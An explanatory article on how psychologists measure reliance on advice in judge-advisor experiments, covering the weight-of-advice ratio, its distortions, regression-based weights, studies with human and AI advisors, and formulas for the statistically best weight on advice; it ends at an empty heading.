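# Weight of Advice and Agreement Rates: How Reliance on Advice Is Measured and What the Measures Can Show

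## What is a judge-advisor experiment, and what does it measure?

Psychologists use judge-advisor experiments to measure how far people follow advice. A participant, called the judge, answers a question, sees an advisor's answer to the same question, and then gives a final answer. The advisor may be a person, an algorithm or a chatbot. Because the judge answers once before seeing the advice, the experimenter can measure how far the judge's final answer has moved towards the advisor's.

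*Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced this arrangement, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. According to *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017), it was meant to fill a gap between research on group decisions, which mostly studied groups of equal partners, and research on individual decisions, which mostly studied people on their own. Neither covered a patient with a doctor's opinion or a manager with a consultant's, where one person advises and the other decides and carries the responsibility. The judge-advisor system keeps that difference in roles but removes most of the social interaction, so that researchers can isolate the effect of the advice itself. By 2006 the literature was large enough for a long review, Bonaccio and Dalal's *Advice taking and decision-making*.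 Studies with an artificial intelligence (AI) system as the advisor surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025).

### One trial, step by step

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give a small worked example. The judge's first estimate is 150. The advisor says 163. The judge's final estimate is 155. The advice lay 13 units away and the judge moved 5 of them, so:

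weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = (155 − 150) / (163 − 150) = 5/13 ≈ 0.38

Weight of advice measures how far the judge moves from the first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between them. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it scores 1, and one who moves halfway scores 0.5. Some trials give values outside that range, or no value at all. Himmelstein and Budescu put the usual average between 0.2 and 0.3, so this judge is a little more receptive than average.

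The weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards the advice. Whether moving was a good idea depends on facts outside the formula, such as the true answer. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess the weight of a person in a photograph, gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, and asked them to guess again. The true weight was 164 pounds. A participant who went from 150 to 155 would have cut the error from 14 pounds to 9, with a weight of advice of 0.38. If the person in the photograph had weighed 140 pounds, the same revision would have raised the error from 10 pounds to 15, and the weight of advice would still have been 0.38.

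The first estimate helps the experimenter distinguish influence from agreement. If the experimenter recorded only final answers, a judge who finished at 163 would appear to have followed the advice, though she might have answered 163 without seeing it. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this objection to studies of AI advice that count how often people's final answers match the system's. A two-stage design, which records the judge's own answer before showing the advice, largely resolves the problem. It doesn't resolve it fully because people who answer a question twice sometimes change their minds unprompted, and measuring how often requires a comparison group that answers twice without advice.

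Asking judges for a first answer can also weaken the influence of advice. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Koehler and Beauregard (2006) and Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that judges ended up closer to the advisor's estimate when they had made none of their own. A person who has written down an estimate has a reason to defend it. The two-stage design therefore measures advice-taking among people who have already taken a position, and it probably understates how much advice influences people who ask for it before thinking about the question.

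### The main design choices

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes a fairly typical judge-advisor experiment. Thirty undergraduates estimated the years of fifteen historical events on a computer, giving a low and a high bound for each. They learned only afterward that there was a second round, in which each question appeared again with their own earlier estimate and an advisor's. In Yaniv's sample question, the student had estimated that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and advisor K had estimated 1830. (It opened in 1869.) The computer drew each piece of advice at random from fifty estimates that other students had given in an earlier study, and the advisor's letter changed from question to question to show that the advice came from a different person. Yaniv never revealed the correct answers. He paid a bonus of one shekel, then about 30 US cents, for each final estimate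 that was more accurate than average.

Experimenters choose almost every element of that set-up, including the advisor, and their choices affect what the resulting number means. In the photograph experiment, the 163 pounds was the average guess of 415 earlier participants. An average comes from people and also from a calculation, so Logg and colleagues could truthfully tell some judges that it came from other participants and others that it came from an algorithm. Because both groups saw the same number, a difference in weight between them has to come from the label. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues add a third kind of source, a hybrid of human and algorithm. Experimenters can also make up the advice. In a later study in the same series, Yaniv had the computer derive it from the judge's own first answer. This let him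 set the exact distance between the two, but it meant that no real person had given the advice.

In most laboratory studies, advice appears on the screen whether or not the judge wants it. Van Swol and colleagues (2017), cited in the review by Kämmer and colleagues, suggest that people may be reluctant to use advice they did not ask for. If so, imposed advice makes judges look more stubborn than they are. By contrast, Gino (2008) found that judges gave more weight to advice they had to buy, perhaps because they took the price as a sign of quality.

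What the experiment can show depends on both the number of trials and whether the judge gets feedback. One photograph yields one number per person, which is enough to compare groups, while fifteen questions show how each individual tends to use advice. If the judge also learns the right answer after every question, and the advisor stays the same, the judge can work out how good the advisor is, but may not do so quickly. In a repeated stock-forecasting task, Leong and Zaki (2018) found that participants started out too optimistic about their advisors and were slow to correct themselves. Yaniv's students couldn't learn this way because they met a new advisor at every question and saw no correct answers, so they had little to go on except how plausible the advisor's number looked.

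Paying judges for accuracy gives them a reason to seek the right answer rather than just look cooperative. Logg and colleagues entered accurate participants in a raffle for ten dollars. They argue that the weight of advice captures a real change in the participant's own judgment, especially when accuracy is rewarded, whereas a stated preference for one advisor over another might not lead to any action.

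### Reliance, trust and grounds

That argument depends on the distinction between reliance and trust. Reliance is acting on advice, while trust is an attitude, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on positive expectations of what the other party will do. Weight of advice measures reliance. Trust often leads to reliance, but people also follow advice to save time or reduce their workload, and sometimes to be polite. According to Treffenstädt, Harvey and Fischer (1997) supposed that judges give even unhelpful advice a token weight so that the advisor will keep offering advice.

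Sah and colleagues (2019) found that admitting to a conflict of interest can increase an advisor's influence, when the judge fears that refusing the advice will look like an accusation. Reliance then rises for a reason unrelated to trust. Conversely, Woolley and Risen (2018), whom Logg and colleagues cite, showed that people will stick with their intuition while openly recognising that some other judgment is more likely to be correct. A questionnaire about trust and a measure of reliance are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

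Reliance can be either warranted deference or abdication. Warranted deference means following advice because of good evidence that the advisor is reliable, and being ready to stop if that evidence changes. Abdication means following advice without such evidence, so the judge would follow it whatever its quality. Suppose two judges in the photograph experiment start at 150 pounds, receive advice of 163, and finish at 163. The first reads that the advice is an average of many people's guesses, knows that such averages tend to be accurate, and would have dismissed a figure of 400. The second types in whatever the screen shows. Both have a weight of advice of 1 and finish one pound from the truth.

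Unlike over-reliance in the sense of following wrong advice, these definitions do not depend on whether the advice was right. If an advisor is right nine times in ten, a judge who defers every time on good evidence will over-rely in the tenth case, and so will a judge who has abdicated. Both will look impeccable in the other nine. The two judges differ in their reasons for following the advice and in what they would do if the advisor got worse. A single trial records neither, because it contains only one piece of advice and no reasons.

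A middling weight does not show whether the judge evaluated the advice. The judge who moved from 150 to 155 may have compared the two estimates carefully, or may habitually move partway toward any advice. Fiedler and colleagues (2019) and Schultze and colleagues (2017), both covered in the review by Kämmer and colleagues, found that judges used advice even when it was obviously poor, which is evidence that something like this habit exists.

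### What the procedure leaves out

In most of these experiments, the judge and advisor do not talk to each other. Treffenstädt notes that many studies replace the advisor with computer-generated numbers or answers from earlier experiments. Even when live participants act as advisors, as in Sniezek and Buckley's work, they only give their advice, so the judge cannot ask questions and the advisor cannot object to being ignored. Treffenstädt's 2017 experiments were, to his knowledge, the first in which advisors could react to what the judge had done.

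Advice in the laboratory also usually comes without reasons, most often as a bare number. People do care about reasons. Participants in a study by Dalal and Bonaccio (2010) said they would rather have more information about the options than a recommendation for one of them. Leaving out reasons also limits the kind of deference an experiment can detect. A judge who sees only "163" has no argument to assess, so any good grounds for following it must concern the source.

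The stakes are also low. Students in Yaniv's experiment could earn at most 15 shekels, about $4.50, in bonuses. Judges in such studies typically get advice from a stranger and decide within minutes on a matter that will never affect them again.

The format is even harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that it needs a clean separation between the person's contribution and the system's, which a long exchange of prompts and replies does not provide. A user may start without an estimate, adopt the system's framing of the problem, and reject its conclusion. In their example, someone choosing between two options accepts a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation, so it is unclear whether that person relied on the chatbot. They propose measures that allow for degrees of reliance, such as how much editing separates a user's draft from the finished text, or a record of what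 the user adopts at each turn.

Field research fills these gaps only in part. Kämmer and colleagues reviewed 143 articles on human advice, published in psychology and management journals between 2006 and 2020. Of these, 81.8 per cent include laboratory experiments and 22.4 per cent include field data (a few have both). The review sorts 121 articles into a behavioural stream, which mostly studies how people use advice once they have it, and 22 into an organisational stream, which mostly studies when and from whom managers seek it. In the organisational studies, judge and advisor usually know each other, the decision can take months, and somebody's reputation may depend on it. But these studies seldom measure how much weight managers gave the advice. Managers recall afterwards how much advice they sought, and researchers often assume that they used it. The review excludes advice from algorithms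 and applied work on medical, legal and financial advice, so its percentages do not describe those fields.

A few findings appear in both laboratory and workplace studies. See and colleagues (2011) found that laboratory participants placed in a position of power used advice less, and that coworkers rated professionals who described themselves as powerful at work as less likely to take advice. The agreement is encouraging, but a coworker's rating is a much less precise measure than a recorded change of estimate. When Van Swol and colleagues (2019) repeated the laboratory part, they also found the effect only for advice that the judge had first turned down and then received anyway.

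## How is weight of advice calculated, and when does the number mislead?

Weight of advice is how far a judge moves from her first estimate toward the advice, divided by the gap between that estimate and the advice. It is 0 if she keeps her first estimate, 0.5 if she moves halfway and 1 if she adopts the advice, but it can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. For example, if a judge first estimates 150 pounds and her advisor says 163, the gap is 13 pounds. If she then drops to 145, she has moved 5 pounds away from the advice, and her weight of advice is −5/13, or −0.38. If she instead goes past the advice to 170, it is 20/13, or 1.54.

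Values outside the range from 0 to 1 are hard to interpret. A judge might overshoot the advice on purpose, because it confirmed her suspicion that her first guess was too low and she thinks the advisor's guess was too low as well. She might also have mistyped, or changed her mind for reasons unrelated to the advisor. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports, citing earlier studies, that such values make up less than 5 per cent of cases.

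### When judge and advisor nearly agree

If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. A judge who estimates 150, receives advice of 150 and stays at 150 may become much more confident in her answer, but her trial drops out of the analysis.

When the advice is close to the first estimate but not equal to it, the formula still gives a value, but often a strange one. Suppose the first estimate is 150 pounds, the advice is 152 and the final estimate is 153. The weight is 3/2, or 1.5. If the advice had been 163, the same three-pound revision would have given a weight of 0.23. Rounding makes the problem worse, because a judge who likes multiples of five and hears 152 will probably either stay at 150, for a weight of 0, or go to 155, for a weight of 2.5.

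A few trials like this can distort an average. If nine judges have a weight of 0.3 and a tenth has 2.5, the mean is 0.52, well above the weight for nine of the ten. Researchers commonly either trim the values, replacing those above 1 with 1 and negative ones with 0, or drop trials in which the gap is smaller than some minimum. Trimming brings the mean here down to 0.37, and dropping the tenth judge brings it to 0.3.

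Trimming introduces its own bias. Suppose some judges ignore the advice but answer slightly differently the second time. If they all start at 150, the advice is 160, and half finish at 147 and half at 153, their weights are −0.3 and 0.3, which correctly average to 0. Trimming raises the −0.3 to 0, so the average becomes 0.15, which looks like modest influence. When nearly all judges adopt the advice, trimming makes the average too low, because it reduces weights above 1 to 1 but leaves those just below 1 unchanged.

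How much these choices matter depends on how many small gaps the data contain. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, calculated the average weight in an online forecasting game in eight ways, using four minimum gaps, each with and without trimming. The average ranged from 0.42 to 0.45 for advice from a supposed human expert, and varied by at most 0.01 for each of the two supposed AI advisors. The choices made little difference because forecasts could run from 0 to 1,000 and only 3 of the 414 rounds in question had a gap below five units. In a task where people's first estimates are often within a unit or two of the advice, the same choices could change the result considerably.

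### One average, different behaviour

Even with clean data, an average weight may not match any individual judge's weight. Suppose ten judges start at 150, the advice is 160, and the mean weight is 0.4. All ten may have moved to 154, or six may have stayed at 150 while four moved to 160. The mean final estimate is 154 in both cases. But if the advice was badly wrong, all ten judges made a moderate error in the first case, while four adopted the bad advice completely in the second.

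The average may also misrepresent what judges believe. Liu and Sinchaisri show that if a judge blends two estimates according to how precise she believes each to be, a weight of w implies that she treats the advice as w/(1 − w) times as precise as her own estimate. A weight of 0.4 would mean she treats it as two-thirds as precise. The group in which six people ignored the advice and four adopted it has an average weight of 0.4, but there is no reason to think anyone in it held that belief.

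Soll and Larrick (2009) pointed out that real weights tend to cluster in this way, with one pile at 0, another at 1, and the rest spread between. Himmelstein and Budescu built their model of advice taking around that pattern. It has two stages:

1. The judge chooses whether to decline the advice (a weight of exactly 0), adopt it (exactly 1) or compromise. Each option has a probability, and the three probabilities add up to 1.
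2. If the judge compromises, she settles on a weight somewhere between 0 and 1. The model treats this weight as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible curve confined to that range, with its own mean.

The average weight then follows from the parts:

average weight = probability of adopting + (probability of compromising × mean weight among compromisers)

Suppose judges decline advice 50 per cent of the time, adopt it 10 per cent of the time and compromise the other 40 per cent, giving it a mean weight of 0.4 when they compromise. The average weight is then 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.26. That falls within the usual range of 0.2 to 0.3, but it is well below the weight judges give the advice when they compromise. If adopting rose to 20 per cent and declining fell to 40, the average would reach 0.36, even if the mean weight in compromises stayed at 0.4.

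Himmelstein and Budescu fit two regressions together to find out what affects each stage. One estimates how a factor, such as the distance between the advice and the first estimate, changes the odds of declining or adopting the advice rather than compromising. The other estimates how the same factor changes the weight that compromisers choose, and how much those weights vary. They reanalysed the experiments of Logg and colleagues and found that the algorithm label acted at the first stage. People gave algorithms more weight because the label made them more likely to adopt the advice outright.

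Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first stage as a low-effort decision and the second as a high-effort judgment, but the weights don't measure effort. A judge can decline advice after thinking hard about it, or average it with their own estimate without thinking. Trimming also causes a problem for the model, because it makes a judge who overshot the advice look like one who adopted it, and a judge who moved away from the advice look like one who declined it.

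*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, applied the model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But responses varied widely across studies and individuals, and in some studies judges declined advice more often than they compromised. A typical weight from the literature is therefore a poor guide to what people will do in a new setting. The same is true of pooled averages, such as the one *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) calculated from 129 datasets.

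Knowing the mix of responses to advice can also change the explanation of a difference between groups. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* reports that Chinese participants relied on advice more than German participants did, though still less than they should have. The difference came from a stronger preference for averaging their own judgment with the advisor's. An average weight would have shown that the Chinese participants relied more on advice, but not whether they were more willing to compromise or to give up their own answer altogether.

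### Near advice and far advice

How much weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their own opinion. Yaniv sorted advice into near, intermediate and far, and found that judges gave near advice the most weight and far advice the least. Schultze and colleagues suspected that these categories were too broad to show how judges weight very close advice.

Twenty-seven undergraduates estimated the airline distance between 60 pairs of European Union capitals. They believed their advisor had ranked 7th out of 100 people in an earlier study. In fact, a computer produced the advice by raising or lowering each student's first estimate by between 5 and 75 per cent, in steps of 5.

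The students gave the nearest advice very little weight. As the gap widened, the weight rose steeply and then slowly declined. Most of the dip at the near end came from students who kept their first estimate, which they did about 80 per cent of the time when the advice was closest to it. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in various foods, produced the same curve. A third extended the gaps to 150 per cent and added an advisor who had supposedly ranked only 78th. Judges again tended to ignore the nearest advice, whichever advisor it came from. The weaker advisor's advice got less weight to begin with, and its slow decline at the far end was barely visible.

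Schultze and colleagues suggest that people have a region of practical equivalence, a range within which they regard another estimate as the same as their own. Someone who has guessed 1,000 kilometres and hears 1,050 may see no disagreement and so keep their guess. Rounding may contribute too, since a person who thinks in hundreds of kilometres would not choose a number between those two.

The students were still using advice that was close to their own estimates. They rated their confidence before and after seeing the advice, and it rose most when the advice was close. In the first experiment, there was no clear gain in confidence once the gap reached about 35 to 40 per cent. A weight of 0 can therefore mean either that someone thought the advisor was wrong or that they thought the advisor agreed with them. An experimenter who reads every 0 as a rejection will underestimate how much people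 use advice. Distinguishing the two reactions requires a further measure, such as the confidence ratings.

The decline in weight at the far end is also easy to misread, because more distant advice still moved people more kilometres. Suppose a judge's first estimate is 1,000. Advice of 1,200 moves her to 1,060, and advice of 1,600 moves her to 1,150. The weight of advice falls from 0.3 to 0.25, but her revision grows from 60 to 150. In all three experiments, revisions kept growing roughly in proportion to the distance between the advice and the first estimate, with no sign of the drop that one theory of attitude change had predicted for very distant opinions.

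Comparisons between groups therefore need care. If experts' first estimates usually lie closer to the advice than novices' do, experts may show a lower average weight even if both groups would treat the same gap in the same way. Reporting the size of the gaps alongside the weights would help, as does separating whether judges use the advice at all from how they average it with their own estimate. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed these data, they traced the low weight of near advice to judges who declined it, and egocentric discounting to the way judges averaged when they compromised.

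### Fitting a weight by regression

Much of the trouble with small gaps comes from dividing by them. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose estimating the weight by regression instead. Rebholz (2023) gives the basic equation, which in words is:

final estimate = weight × advice + (1 − weight) × first estimate + error

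The analysis estimates the weight that best predicts the final estimates across many trials. The error term absorbs mistakes and changes of mind unrelated to the advice, which the ratio formula would count as responses to it. In a mixed-effects version, the weight has an overall average plus an adjustment for each judge and each question, so one stubborn participant or one odd question need not distort the result. The equation can also let the weight vary with the advisor's label or the judge's expertise.

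Regression can also estimate a separate weight for each of several pieces of advice, whereas the ratio formula handles only one. Rebholz applied regression to an experiment by Molleman and colleagues (2020), in which judges saw three pieces of advice together, and found no evidence that the judges weighted the three differently.

Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game shows how much the choice of method can matter. The 69 participants played city managers as a university course assignment. In each round they read a short description of a municipal problem, forecast a number, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive, then saw advice and forecast again. The advice supposedly came from the city's own decision-support system ("enterprise AI"), an outside assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert, but the experimenters had fixed all the numbers in advance. Each participant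 had two rounds with each advisor alone, which gave 138 rounds per advisor.

Liu and Sinchaisri summarised those rounds in two ways. They fitted a single weight for each advisor to all the rounds. They also averaged the ordinary ratio within each participant and then across participants, after trimming and after dropping gaps below five units.

| Advisor | Weight fitted by regression | Average of individual ratios |
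|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The figures come from the same forecasts but differ in size and even in order. Participants gave the enterprise AI the most weight when weight is calculated by regression, and the least when it is calculated by averaging.

This happens because rounds with large gaps count far more in the regression. Before any limits are applied, the fitted weight is an average of the individual ratios, each weighted by the square of its gap. Suppose a participant ignores advice that is 10 units away in one round and moves 70 units toward advice that is 100 units away in another. The ratios are 0 and 0.7, and their plain average is 0.35. In the regression, the second round counts a hundred times as much as the first, so the fitted weight is 0.69.

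For the enterprise AI, then, participants must have tended to give more weight to advice that was further from their own forecast. A plausible explanation is that some people realised from the advice that their first forecasts were far off. Both figures are valid, but the average of ratios describes the share of the gap that participants closed in a typical round, while the fitted weight is the one that best accounts for how many units their forecasts changed. A few large revisions can dominate the fitted weight, and the estimate for the enterprise AI was uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.42 to 0.79. Adding back five participants whom the main analysis had left out raised the estimate from 0.65 to 0.70.

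The experiment gives little reason to rank the advisors by either method. The intervals for the fitted weights overlap heavily, and none of the differences between the averaged ratios was statistically significant. Each advisor also appeared with different forecasting problems, in the same order for everyone, so even a real difference could have come from the problems rather than the advisors.

When participants saw recommendations from both the enterprise AI and the personal AI, the fitted weights were 0.37 and 0.28, with 0.35 left on their own first forecast. In another part of the game, participants who wanted the personal AI's advice had to type in a code before time ran out. They obtained the advice in 50.7 per cent of rounds when the code had four characters and in 24.6 per cent when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 participants did not obtain it in any of the ten rounds. A weight measured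 on displayed advice will therefore overstate the influence of an advisor whose advice people have to make an effort to get.

Regression doesn't solve the problem of mixed strategies either. If six judges ignore the advice and four adopt it, and their gaps are equal, the fitted weight is 0.4, the same as the average. In later rounds, Liu and Sinchaisri set the enterprise AI's recommendation so that its error exactly offset the personal AI's. Using the weights fitted earlier, they predicted an average forecasting error of 22.2 units, and the actual figure was 24.9. But the individual forecasts implied by those weights differed from participants' actual forecasts by 30.2 units on average. The weights came close to predicting the group's average error but didn't describe its members very well. A mixed-effects model could do better because it gives each person a weight, but it needs more than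 two rounds per person to do so reliably.

### What judges would have done anyway

Every figure so far counts the change from first to final estimate as a response to the advice, except for what a regression treats as error. But some of that change would have happened without any advice. Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, studied people who estimated the same quantity more than once on their own. One person's estimates differ enough that combining them can improve accuracy, a smaller version of the benefit of combining estimates from many people.

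Random second thoughts cancel out in an untrimmed average, but trimming can make them look like influence. Second thoughts that tend toward the truth are a bigger problem, because good advice lies in the same direction. For example, if judges start at 150 pounds and would drift to 152 on reflection, and the advice is 163, that drift alone produces a weight of 2/13, or 0.15.

To estimate how much of the average weight would have appeared without advice, an experimenter can have a control group answer twice without seeing any and calculate its members' weights using the advice they would have seen. If the advised group averages 0.38 and the control group 0.15, the advice accounts for 0.23. The subtraction works only for group averages, because nobody can tell which advised judges would have changed their minds anyway.

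Claims that advice improved accuracy also need a comparison with people who revise their forecasts without advice. In the first part of the forecasting game, the average error fell from 69.4 units before the advice to 45.6 after it. But participants also had a second chance to think, and no group made a second forecast without advice. Liu and Sinchaisri therefore describe the improvement as a change within the round and do not claim that the advice caused all of it.

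Such a control group doesn't remove the effect of asking for a first estimate. In *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, Himmelstein and Budescu liken asking for one to an experimental treatment. But without first estimates, the experimenter can't calculate anyone's weight of advice.

An experimenter can still calculate an average weight by randomly assigning people to see the advice or not, and giving everyone who sees it the same advice. Suppose people who answer once without advice average 150 pounds, and people who see advice of 163 pounds before answering average 158. The advice has moved the group's average by 8 of the 13 pounds, a weight of 0.62. Attachment to a stated first estimate can't affect this figure, but we can't tell from it whether everyone moved part of the way or some people copied the advice.

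## How much weight should advice get?

If a judge and an advisor are equally accurate, unbiased (neither tends to guess too high or too low) and independent (one person's error gives no clue to the other's), the judge does best to average their two estimates. This means giving the advice a weight of 0.5, which researchers usually use as the benchmark for judging whether people rely on advice too little or too much.

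The weight of 0.5 is best over many questions. On any single question, the ideal weight depends on the true figure, which the judge doesn't know, so she needs a weight that works well on average.

Averaging works because errors partly cancel. Suppose the true figure is 164 pounds, the judge says 150 and the advisor says 174. They miss by 14 and 10 in opposite directions, and their average of 162 misses by only 2. If the advisor had said 160, both would have been too low, and their average of 155 would have missed by 9, the average of their errors of 14 and 4. So averaging is never worse than picking one of the two estimates at random, and it is better whenever they fall on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll call bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006). In their experiments, many people wrongly thought that averaging is no more accurate than a random pick.

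To see why the best weight is exactly half, suppose both people have a typical error of 20 pounds (the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more). With a weight of w on the advice, the average squared error of the final estimate is (1 − w)² × 400 + w² × 400. That comes to 400 if the judge either ignores the advice or adopts it completely, and 200 if she averages the two estimates, which cuts her typical error from 20 pounds to 14.1. The error changes fairly little near the best weight, so a judge who gives the advice a weight of only 0.3 has a typical error of 15.2 pounds and still gets about four-fifths of the improvement.

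### When one person is more accurate

Let s be the judge's typical error, a the advisor's, and r the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. The judge's final error is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the advisor's. Squaring this and averaging over many questions gives:

average squared error = (1 − w)²s² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s·a

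The best weight is at the bottom of this curve, where the slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)s² + 2wa² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·s·a = 0

Solving for w gives:

best weight on advice = (s² − r·s·a) / (s² + a² − 2·r·s·a)

Bates and Granger derived this result in 1969 for combining two forecasts. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) examines the case where the forecasts have similar errors.

Suppose the judge's typical error is 20 pounds and the advisor's is 10. If their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is 20²/(20² + 10²), or 0.8. The judge should move most of the way to the advice, but not all the way, because even a rough estimate contains some information that the advisor lacks. Combining the two estimates gives a typical error of 8.9 pounds, lower than the advisor's 10.

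If the correlation is 0.5, then r·s·a is 100, and the best weight is (400 − 100)/(500 − 200) = 1, so the judge should adopt the advice outright. Her error here is the advisor's error plus an unrelated error of her own, so mixing in her estimate would only add noise.

The table gives the best weight for several correlations, with s = 20 and a = 10 throughout.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on advice | Typical error at that weight | Typical error from averaging |
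|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 9.8 | 12.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 8.9 | 14.3 |

The last row shows that the best weight can exceed 1. When errors are this closely correlated, the judge and advisor usually miss in the same direction, and the judge usually misses by more. If she says 150 and the advisor says 163, the truth is probably above 163, and the formula puts her final estimate at about 167. Overshooting the advice can therefore be good reasoning, even if it looks like a typing mistake, though a judge would need to know a lot about both sets of errors to do it on purpose.

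Few judges know that much, and small mistakes about accuracy can greatly change the best weight. Radchenko and colleagues found that this weight is most unstable when the judge's and advisor's errors are highly correlated and similar in size. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the judge's typical error is 20. If the advisor's is 19, the best weight is 0.75, but if it is 21, the best weight is 0.26. The choice hardly matters in this case, because averaging would raise the typical error only about 0.1 above the lowest possible figure, whether the advisor's error is 19 or 21.

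The formula also assumes that neither person is biased and that errors in both directions are equally bad. If an advisor always guesses ten pounds too low, the person receiving the advice should add ten pounds before deciding how much weight to give it. The best weights can also change when one kind of error is worse than the other, as when underestimating a load is more dangerous than overestimating it. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that the best weights depend strongly on how much worse one kind of error is and how lopsided the errors are.

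### Which benchmark fits which experiment?

*Combination of Forecasts*, a set of course notes, points out that if the judge and advisor are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 however correlated their errors are. A higher correlation only reduces the benefit of averaging. If each has a typical error of 20, averaging lowers the error to 14.1 when their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 17.3 when the correlation is 0.5.

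Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, say that averaging is also correct when the judge and advisor come from the same population and the judge has no valid information about which of them is better. That describes Yaniv's students, who received other students' estimates of historical dates. Some must have known more history than others, but that doesn't change the benchmark for the group. If one student should give another a weight of 0.8, the second should give the first 0.2 when they swap roles. The two weights always add to 1, so with random pairing they average 0.5.

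The benchmark is different when the advice is an average. In Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment, the advice, 163 pounds, was the mean guess of 415 earlier participants. A judge with no reason to think herself better or worse than they were should count her own guess as one of 416 and give the advice a weight of 415/416, or 0.998. This holds even if people tend to guess too low, because her own guess will probably be too low for the same reason. A judge who weighted the advice and her own guess equally would therefore have given the advice about half the weight it deserved.

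An experimenter who made up the advice, or who doesn't know how accurate it is, can't say how much weight it deserved. Comparing two groups will still show which relied on the advice more, but not which was closer to the right amount.

### Averaging, choosing and weighting

Soll and Larrick (2009) compared two strategies that don't require people to work out correlations: averaging the estimates and choosing the one that seems better. In their PAR model, which strategy does better depends on the probability that the judge can tell who is more accurate, the difference in accuracy, and the redundancy, or overlap, between the two estimates. They found that averaging did better across a wide range of conditions, yet people tended to choose one estimate instead. According to Bednarik and Schultze, judges in Soll and Larrick's four experiments chose one estimate in close to half of the cases and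 averaged in about a fifth.

Choosing one estimate can produce a much larger error than averaging if the judge picks the wrong person. If the judge's typical error is 20 pounds, the advisor's is 10, and their errors are independent, averaging gives an average squared error of 125. Using only the advisor's estimate gives 100, and using only her own gives 400. Choosing therefore beats averaging only if she picks the advisor more than about 92 per cent of the time, even though the advisor's typical error is half hers.

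If she could always tell who was more accurate, she should average the two estimates unless one person's mean squared error was more than three times the other's, as with typical errors of about 17 and 10. Beyond that point, she should use only the more accurate person's estimate. Bednarik and Schultze derive this threshold assuming that the two people's errors are independent. If both tend to err in the same direction, averaging cancels less of the error, and choosing one estimate becomes the better strategy at a lower ratio.

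Bednarik and Schultze added a third strategy, weighting the two estimates by how accurate each person seems. Judges use it in roughly a third of cases. With perfect knowledge, a judge must do at least as well with this strategy as with the other two, because she could set the weight to 0.5 or 1 if that were best. To study what happens when a judge is wrong about the difference in accuracy, they multiplied the true ratio of squared errors by a factor that represents her mistake.

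The next table applies their model to the same judge and advisor, with typical errors of 20 and 10. The advisor's average squared error is a quarter of the judge's. A judge who overrates herself threefold believes it is three-quarters of her own, and at fivefold she believes it is one and a quarter times her own.

| How the judge sees the difference | Typical error if she averages | If she chooses | If she weights |
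|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 11.2 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| Overrates herself threefold | 11.2 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| Overrates herself fivefold | 11.2 | 20.0 | 12.0 |

In the middle row, she still recognises that the advisor is better but greatly underestimates the difference. Bednarik and Schultze found that choosing beats weighting only in this kind of situation. In the last row, she wrongly thinks she is better than the advisor. Choosing then leads her to ignore the advice, while weighting reduces her accuracy much less because it still gives the advisor a weight of 0.44.

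More generally, weighting beat averaging whenever the difference in accuracy was at least moderate and the judge could roughly estimate it. For example, if her typical error is 50 per cent larger than the advisor's, she can misjudge the ratio of their errors by half in either direction and still be more accurate than if she averaged. When the difference is small or hard to detect, she should average.

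The strategies therefore require different knowledge. A judge who averages needs only a reason to think that neither person is far better than the other. A judge who chooses needs to know who is better, but not by how much. A judge who weights the estimates needs to know by how much, and how closely the errors are correlated. Bednarik and Schultze leave out the correlation, which lets them argue that a judge with one advisor has only one ratio to estimate. People who combine many opinions have to estimate many such quantities, and their mistakes add up, which is why simple averages usually beat weighted ones in large groups. Leaving out the correlation adds little error in the example used here. If the correlation is really 0.5 and the judge assumes it is 0, she gives the advice a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, and her typical error rises from 10 to 10.6.

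### Disagreement between peers

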